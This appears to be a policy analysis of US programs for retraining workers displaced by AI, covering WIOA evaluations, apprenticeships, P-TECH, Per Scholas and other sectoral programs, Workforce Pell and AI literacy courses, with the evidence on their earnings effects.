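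A later version adds data through 2024 and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. For workers from jobs highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses in skills that complement AI. This suggests that displaced clerks have usually done better by moving to less exposed work than by retraining for another highly exposed job.

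Vouchers can't be counted on to produce gains like these in a downturn, though. The job market was exceptionally good for job seekers in 2022, and the researchers suggested in the first version of their paper that a certificate may count for more when employers are short of applicants. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is also very large compared with typical earnings of around $30,000 a year, especially for courses that cost the government about $2,000.

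As in the 2012 evaluation of TAA, matching cannot fully account for a worker's determination, so some of that gain may reflect the kind of people who train. Mathematica cites two earlier studies of WIA training that also compared trainees with similar non-trainees. Both found gains for people in the Adult program but none for displaced workers two or more years after they enrolled.

### Better pay, similar work

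Jacobs and Canedy are less hopeful in their newer study. They score each participant on three things: the change in wages (half the score), whether the new job involves less routine mental work (a quarter), and whether it involves less routine manual work (a quarter). Among people with adequate records, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation.

More than 75 percent of trainees earned more after the program than before. Only 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks. Even the wage gains may have had little to do with the training. People often enter a program just after their earnings have dropped, and some would have recovered without training. Trainees had also been earning only about half as much as other participants, so they had more room to improve.

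The scores leave out people who did not find work, which makes the results look better than they should. A 10 percent sample of the 23 million records also produced only 22,972 scores, which implies that about 1 percent of the records had the wage and occupation data needed to calculate one.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Earlier computers could automate routine work, but Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that moving to less routine work can increase a person's exposure to AI. Truck driving, the most common occupation after training at 16.1 percent of trainees, shows how much the choice of measure matters. A language model can do little of a trucker's work, so a customer service representative who becomes a trucker is less exposed to that kind of AI. But companies are already developing self-driving trucks.

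Jacobs and Canedy found the best results among apprentices, although they do not claim that apprenticeship caused them.

### What Congress did next

Congress nearly rewrote WIOA, its main workforce program, in December 2024, the same month the task force recommended that it evaluate such programs. WIOA's authorization had expired in 2020, leaving it dependent on annual appropriations. The House passed a renewal 378 to 26 in April 2024, and in December negotiators from both parties put a compromise version into a year-end spending package. Republican leaders abandoned that package after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked it, and the shorter bill that passed left out the renewal.

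A House subcommittee returned to the subject on March 4, 2026, in the fifth in a series of hearings on preparing the country for AI. ACTE (2026), an association for career and technical education, lists witnesses from a wireless industry group, a community college, an apprenticeship organization and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Community College Daily's *WIOA revamp needed to boost employer-led training* (2026), witnesses and legislators wanted to update WIOA and support employer-led training.

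The two parties stressed different problems. In his opening statement, Burgess Owens, a Utah Republican, said that 44 percent of workers' core skills would change within five years. Bobby Scott of Virginia, the full committee's senior Democrat, said in remarks published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats that the country had not been investing in its workforce system "for quite some time".

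The committee approved a new renewal bill, the Stronger Workforce for America Act, on April 21, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026) reports that the vote this time was 19 to 14 along party lines. Democrats objected that moving adult education programs to the Labor Department would help dismantle the Department of Education. The loss of bipartisan support matters because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

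The bill would also reserve money for vouchers and on-the-job learning, according to a summary in CAPPS's *Education & Workforce Committee Unveils WIOA Reauthorization*. CAPPS represents private career schools in California, which stand to gain from more vouchers. Unless Congress increases the total budget, money reserved for training will have to come from other services, including the staff help that did better in Mathematica's experiment. The case for on-the-job learning is stronger, since an employer who trains someone already has a job for them.

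Other members of Congress have proposed separate measures on AI and work. In June 2026 the research group GovAI reviewed six bills introduced over the year to mid-March, in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*:

- AI Workforce PREPARE Act
- AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act
- AI Workforce Training Act
- Economy of the Future Commission Act (2026)
- Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act (2026)
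- Workforce of the Future Act (2025)

Together the bills would mainly improve data on how AI affects jobs and support training through pilots, grants and employer tax credits. Some of the money would go to evaluating programs, which is close to what the task force recommended. GovAI calls the bills first steps and doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. TAA's investigators had the same difficulty with trade. GovAI also questions whether the training measures could grow fast enough if AI displaces workers faster or in greater numbers than earlier technologies did.

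That doubt seems well founded, though more for good training than for training in general. At the 2019 average of $1,854 each, courses for a million people would cost less than $2 billion. But the programs with strong evaluations that Deming and colleagues describe, such as Year Up and Per Scholas, cost between $8,000 and $35,000 per person, or $8 billion to $35 billion for a million people. They train groups of students for a particular industry, support them throughout and employ staff to work with employers. Even with the money, hiring those staff and finding enough willing employers would take years.

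## Apprenticeships, community colleges and AI literacy

The task force's workforce chapter is mostly about people who still have jobs or have not started one yet. The task force wants to train more people to build and maintain AI systems, and to teach everyone else to work with them. The chapter mixes these two aims, although a future machine-learning engineer and a payroll clerk with a new chatbot need very different courses. It discusses displaced workers in only a few short passages, so a program could do everything the task force hopes for and still not help them.

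### Fewer computer science students

The task force cited surging enrollment in computer science as a sign that Americans were already preparing for AI work. That was a fair description in December 2024, since American colleges had awarded more than 110,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2023, up from about 51,000 in 2013.

Enrollment has since fallen. In fall 2026, the field had over 12 percent fewer undergraduates than a year earlier, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported that October. Over two years, enrollment fell 18 percent in undergraduate programs and 27 percent in graduate programs, while undergraduate enrollment across all fields rose slightly. Press coverage linked the drop to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs.

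Students who avoid computer science may be overreacting to the job market. After the dot-com crash, computer science degrees fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009, and a few years later employers were complaining of shortages. A student who entered the field in 2026 would graduate around 2030, when demand could be quite different. Still, the chapter treats a shortage of technical people as the main problem, and students no longer seem to believe there is one.

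### Registered apprenticeships

An apprentice is an employee from the first day. The National Apprenticeship Act of 1937 directs the Labor Secretary to promote standards that protect apprentices, but it does not fund training. A sponsor, which may be an employer, a joint employer-union committee, or a college, designs a program and registers it with the Labor Department or a state agency. For time-based programs, federal rules require at least 2,000 hours of supervised work, or about a year, and recommend 144 hours of classes a year. Other programs let apprentices advance by demonstrating skills. Apprentices' pay must rise as they progress, and those who finish receive a nationally recognized certificate.

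Apprenticeships avoid two weaknesses of WIOA vouchers because trainees have a wage to live on and employers have little reason to teach skills they don't need. But nobody can start until an employer hires them, and employers take on the fewest trainees in recessions, when the most people need retraining.

The best-known estimate of how apprenticeships affect earnings comes from a ten-state study that Mathematica published in 2012. In the sixth year after enrolling, apprentices earned about $6,600 more than similar people who had not taken part. Without random assignment, Mathematica compared apprentices who stayed in their programs for different lengths of time. Those who left early may have been less suited to the work, or their employers may have been in trouble, so the true effect could well be smaller. Jacobs and Canedy's good results for apprentices under WIOA have a similar weakness,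 because employers had already selected these people.

Fewer than 35 percent of apprentices finish their programs, according to the Labor Department. Some of the others leave for better jobs that use what they have learned, which is not really a failure, but they don't earn the certificate.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on skilled trades that told three cabinet secretaries to plan for more than a million new active apprentices a year. The country had about 680,000 active apprentices in fiscal 2024. The Labor Department awarded states about $84 million for apprenticeships in mid-2025 and announced another $145 million in early 2026, which it would pay according to results. Divided among the roughly 320,000 additional apprentices needed to bring the total to a million, that money comes to about $700 each, so employers would have to bear nearly all the cost.

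It is doubtful that they will. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists several obstacles to better workforce training, including rules that favor investment in capital over labor. A company choosing between AI software and a trainee may therefore have a financial reason to buy the software. The order's emphasis on trades also limits what it offers to displaced office workers. Data centers need many electricians, and an insurance clerk could become one, but the training takes several years on an apprentice's wage, and not everyone can do the work.

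### The company behind the college AI program

Community colleges are cheaper and more widespread than apprenticeships, and they admit almost anyone. The task force gives two examples of what they can do. The first is the chipmaker Intel's AI program at more than 85 colleges, though the chapter doesn't name the company. The task force took this example from a report by the nonprofit Jobs for the Future.

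According to Intel's *AI Education Workforce Program in the US*, colleges get more than 700 hours of course material, training for their teachers and guidance on putting it into practice. A college can use the material for a certificate, part of an existing course or a full two-year degree. The program began in 2020. Miami Dade College later said the program had reached more than 116 colleges in 41 states and offered over 1,000 hours of material.

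These numbers measure how widely Intel has distributed its courses, not whether students finish them or find work. A college that adds a few hours of Intel's material to a business course counts the same as one with a new degree. CSET found that AI programs were still uncommon at community colleges, which awarded few degrees and certificates in fields related to AI jobs. Federal funding has also been modest. Congress has provided $265 million in Strengthening Community Colleges Training Grants since 2021, less than half of what TAA received in fiscal 2019 alone.

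### Has P-TECH proven itself?

The second example is P-TECH, a type of school that joins a high school, a community college and an employer. Students start at about 14 and have six years to earn a high school diploma and a free two-year degree in a technical field. The employer offers internships, mentors and workplace visits. IBM helped set up the first school, in Brooklyn, and gave graduates of the two-year degree priority for entry-level jobs. More than 200 such schools now operate in 13 states, and others in as many as 27 other countries.

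The task force says P-TECH has "proven" the approach. A National Academies committee that Congress had asked to study AI and work also praised the model in late 2024, according to Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*.

By then the research firm MDRC had completed the first rigorous evaluation. *P-TECH 9-14 Pathways to Success* (Rosen, Alterman and colleagues, 2023) covers the first seven schools in New York City. The city allocated places by lottery when too many pupils applied, so the researchers could compare applicants who won places with those who didn't over the seven years after they entered ninth grade.

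Lottery winners were 38 percentage points more likely than losers to have an internship during high school, and 46 percent of winners took a college course before leaving, compared with 20 percent of losers. But winners were no more likely to graduate from high school in four years. After seven years, 13 percent of winners had a college degree, compared with 8 percent of losers.

Young men accounted for nearly all of that difference, with figures of 13 percent and 3 percent. Young women earned degrees at about the same rate in both groups. Expanding the model tenfold might therefore do a lot for boys who would otherwise skip college but little for girls.

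A gain of 5 percentage points is respectable for a study that began with ninth graders, many of whom were never going to enroll in college. The gain may grow, since most students were still in college when the study ended. But 87 percent of the winners had not earned a degree a year after the six-year program should have ended. One likely reason is that most of the schools weren't trying to get as many students as possible through the two-year degree. Only two of the seven principals told the researchers they encouraged students to stay for it. The others preferred to prepare students for whatever they wanted to do next.

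The cost results were inconclusive. High school cost about 17 percent more per student for lottery winners, partly because the schools were small. Rosen and colleagues calculated the cost per college degree for two entering classes. P-TECH cost less per degree for one class and more for the other, whose students took fewer college courses in high school and earned degrees at about the same rate as the comparison group.

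The evaluation did not cover employment or earnings, the most important outcomes for a program that promises a route into industry. MDRC's *P-TECH Postsecondary Outcomes* describes a larger study, now under way in several states, that will track results including earnings in the first years of work. For now, the program is promising but not proven. Whatever the new study finds, a six-year program for teenagers is not a model for retraining a 45-year-old who has just lost a job.

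More degrees may not lead to higher pay, either. In 2010 researchers began a lottery-based study of ASAP, a City University of New York program that gives community college students intensive advice and financial help. After 14 years, 57.7 percent of those offered a place had a degree, nearly 8 percentage points more than in the control group, according to CCRC, a Columbia University center that studies community colleges. But Technical Education Post's *14-Year Community College Study Finds More Degrees—but No Clear Earnings Gain* reports that the researchers could not detect an increase in annual earnings in New York State. They couldn't see what people earned after moving elsewhere, and a study of similar programs in Ohio did find earnings gains six to eight years after enrollment. Still, it would be rash to assume that P-TECH's extra degrees will raise earnings.

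### Training for one local industry

The strongest evidence for retraining adults comes from sectoral programs, which prepare people for jobs in one local industry and involve its employers in the teaching. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, examine programs that screen applicants carefully, teach both an occupation and workplace habits, and provide support services. In four sets of randomized trials, participants earned 14 to 38 percent more in the year after training.

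Per Scholas, which began in the Bronx, is especially relevant because it trains people for jobs in information technology. The course takes 15 weeks and costs about $8,000 per person. Employers help shape the curriculum, and staff help graduates find jobs such as help desk technician. *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (Arnold Ventures, 2025) covers two randomized trials of the program. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for the long-term follow-ups of the second trial. In that trial, 700 applicants entered a lottery between 2011 and 2013.

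| Year after the lottery | Average earnings, offered Per Scholas | Average earnings, not offered it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 |

Over the ten years, people offered the program earned about $42,000, or 16 percent, more than those who were not. Few training programs have done as well for so long. Most of the benefit came from better-paid work, since the two groups were about equally likely to have a job from the fifth year on.

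The differences in the last two years are small enough to be due to chance. Arnold Ventures suggests that the gap may have narrowed or that the estimates may have become less precise as people's earnings spread out. The table shows the control group catching up, as its earnings rose $3,500 between the eighth and ninth years while the Per Scholas group's rose only about $500. AI is unlikely to be the cause, since nearly all of this happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But the same course may not raise earnings as much from now on, because chatbots are quite good at answering routine technical questions, which is a large part of help desk work.

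Other sectoral programs have also produced lasting earnings gains. Project QUEST, which trains people in Texas for health care jobs, raised self-reported annual earnings by $5,596 in the sixth year, and Arnold Ventures says state wage records show that the gains continued in later follow-ups. A 2026 Arnold Ventures summary describes a year-long technology and finance program for adults aged 18 to 24, evidently Year Up, that raised annual earnings by $8,251, or 30 percent, in the seventh year. That trial involved 2,544 people at eight sites, so the result is harder to attribute to one exceptional organization.

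The model is hard to copy. Per Scholas was one of four organizations that used the same basic design in a trial called WorkAdvance. MDRC's *New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings* (2016) reports an average earnings gain of 14 percent after two years, but the results ranged from no gain at one site to 26 percent at another. MDRC's later *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* warns that not every sectoral program will raise employment and earnings.

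TechHire, a set of federal grants for training in technology jobs, was less successful. *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Gasper, Baier and colleagues, 2023) used random assignment and found no effect on employment or earnings after two years. Access to the programs only modestly increased the share of people who completed training, and staff struggled to get employers involved and to help graduates find jobs. Congress can fund technology courses more easily than good relationships with local employers, so these results are a serious warning.

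These programs also suit low earners better than well-paid workers who lose their jobs. Per Scholas looks for applicants who can complete the course but could not easily find a job without it. In its first trial, the average applicant had earned $10,833 in the previous year. A job paying around $40,000 would more than triple that income, but a claims adjuster who earned $70,000 before an insurer automated the work would still be much worse off. Sectoral training might help the adjuster find a job sooner, but a 15-week course is unlikely to restore the old salary.

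### Certificates and Workforce Pell

The task force admits that many employers don't recognize the certificates workers earn on short courses. A certificate saves an employer from having to assess an applicant's skills, but only if the employer knows and trusts it. Per Scholas deals with this by preparing students for an established industry certification and asking employers what to teach. A new "AI specialist" certificate from a college unfamiliar to local managers may be worth very little.

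Congress has nevertheless increased funding for short courses. Pell grants help students from lower-income families pay for college, and until recently a course generally had to last at least 15 weeks to qualify. In July 2025 Congress created Workforce Pell, which extends the grants to job-related courses of eight to 15 weeks from July 2026. Unlike ordinary Pell grants, these are open to people who already have a bachelor's degree. That could help office workers who lose their jobs to AI, if their household income is low enough.

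Congress added stricter conditions than WIOA's. A state's governor must approve each course as preparation for work that is in demand or well paid. At least 70 percent of students must complete the course, and at least 70 percent must find a job. The price is capped at the amount graduates earn above 150 percent of the federal poverty line for a single person, a threshold of $23,475 in 2025. If graduates earned $29,388, the median that the task force quoted for WIOA programs, the college could charge about $5,900, before an adjustment for local prices.

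The cap should keep out the most overpriced courses. Its weakness is that it compares graduates' earnings with the poverty line instead of with what they would have earned without the course. A course that enrolls experienced office workers could pass easily without teaching them much, while one that takes people with no work history might raise their pay a lot and still fail. The job placement rule has the same flaw, because it will give colleges a reason to choose students who would have found work without help.

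There is little evidence on whether the grants will raise earnings. In an earlier experiment, the Education Department offered Pell grants for short courses by lottery, which led more people to enroll and finish. But WIA vouchers also paid mainly for short courses, and Mathematica's experiment found no clear earnings benefit from adding the vouchers. According to Work Shift, the National Academies committee called for research on short programs that teach specific skills in high demand. Congress approved the funding about eight months later.

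### Can AI literacy protect a job?

The task force compares AI literacy with digital literacy, and the two have something in common. Word processors and web browsers spread to nearly every office, and people who couldn't use them had trouble getting hired. Many jobs may soon likewise require some skill with AI. If so, workers without it would be at a disadvantage, and a short course would be a cheap way to teach them.

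An AI literacy course would not necessarily raise anyone's pay. Alan Krueger found in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) that American workers who used a computer on the job earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who didn't. Many people attributed the difference to computer skills. But John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997) that German workers who used a pencil earned a similar premium. Giving workers pencils wouldn't raise their wages. Employers had given both tools mainly to people in jobs that already paid well. Surveys showing that workers with AI skills earn more could be misleading for the same reason.

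Even if AI literacy gives a worker an advantage, that advantage may disappear once a national campaign teaches it widely. The first bookkeeper in town to master AI can take clients from the others, but if all of them master it, none has an advantage and the town may need fewer bookkeepers. There seems to be no randomized study of whether AI literacy courses help people keep their jobs longer or earn more. Until there is one, AI literacy is best seen as something workers may need to compete at all, and as a poor substitute for help after a layoff.

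CSET reports that technical skills now go out of date in less than five years on average. It also reports that nearly 58 percent of the skills needed in growing occupations are foundational, social or thinking skills, such as mathematics, negotiation and solving complex problems, while about 27 percent are technical. Teaching people to check an AI tool's answers and notice when they are relying on it too much should stay useful longer than a course on one chatbot's interface, which will soon be out of date. CSET warns that overreliance on AI tools can interfere with learning, which is a problem for plans to use those tools to retrain people cheaply.

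Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media supports the task force's proposals for school curricula and teacher training. She told Iyer and Hendrix that AI literacy helps consumers recognize bias, manipulation and threats to privacy. That is a good reason to teach it whether or not it saves jobs. She faulted the task force for overlooking the Digital Equity Act, a 2021 law that provided $2.75 billion for teaching digital skills and getting people online. Her criticism was sound, but in May 2025 President Trump called the law unconstitutional, and the Commerce Department canceled its grants.

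Trump signed an order on AI education in April 2025, the same day he signed the skilled trades order. It mostly concerns schoolchildren. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, made AI training for teachers a priority for federal grants, and required the Labor Secretary to seek more apprenticeships in AI-related work.

The Labor Department has dealt more directly with adults. In August 2025 it encouraged states to spend WIOA money on AI literacy, and in February 2026 it published a framework for the courses. The department wants people to learn the basic principles of AI, explore its uses, give it good instructions, evaluate what it produces and use it responsibly. The framework is sensible and close to the House task force's definition. But Congress provided no new money for it, so every AI literacy class a state buys with WIOA funds leaves less for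 other services. States already have to report what WIOA participants earn after they leave. If a few states offered the classes by lottery, they could find out within a year or two whether the classes were worth the cuts to other services.
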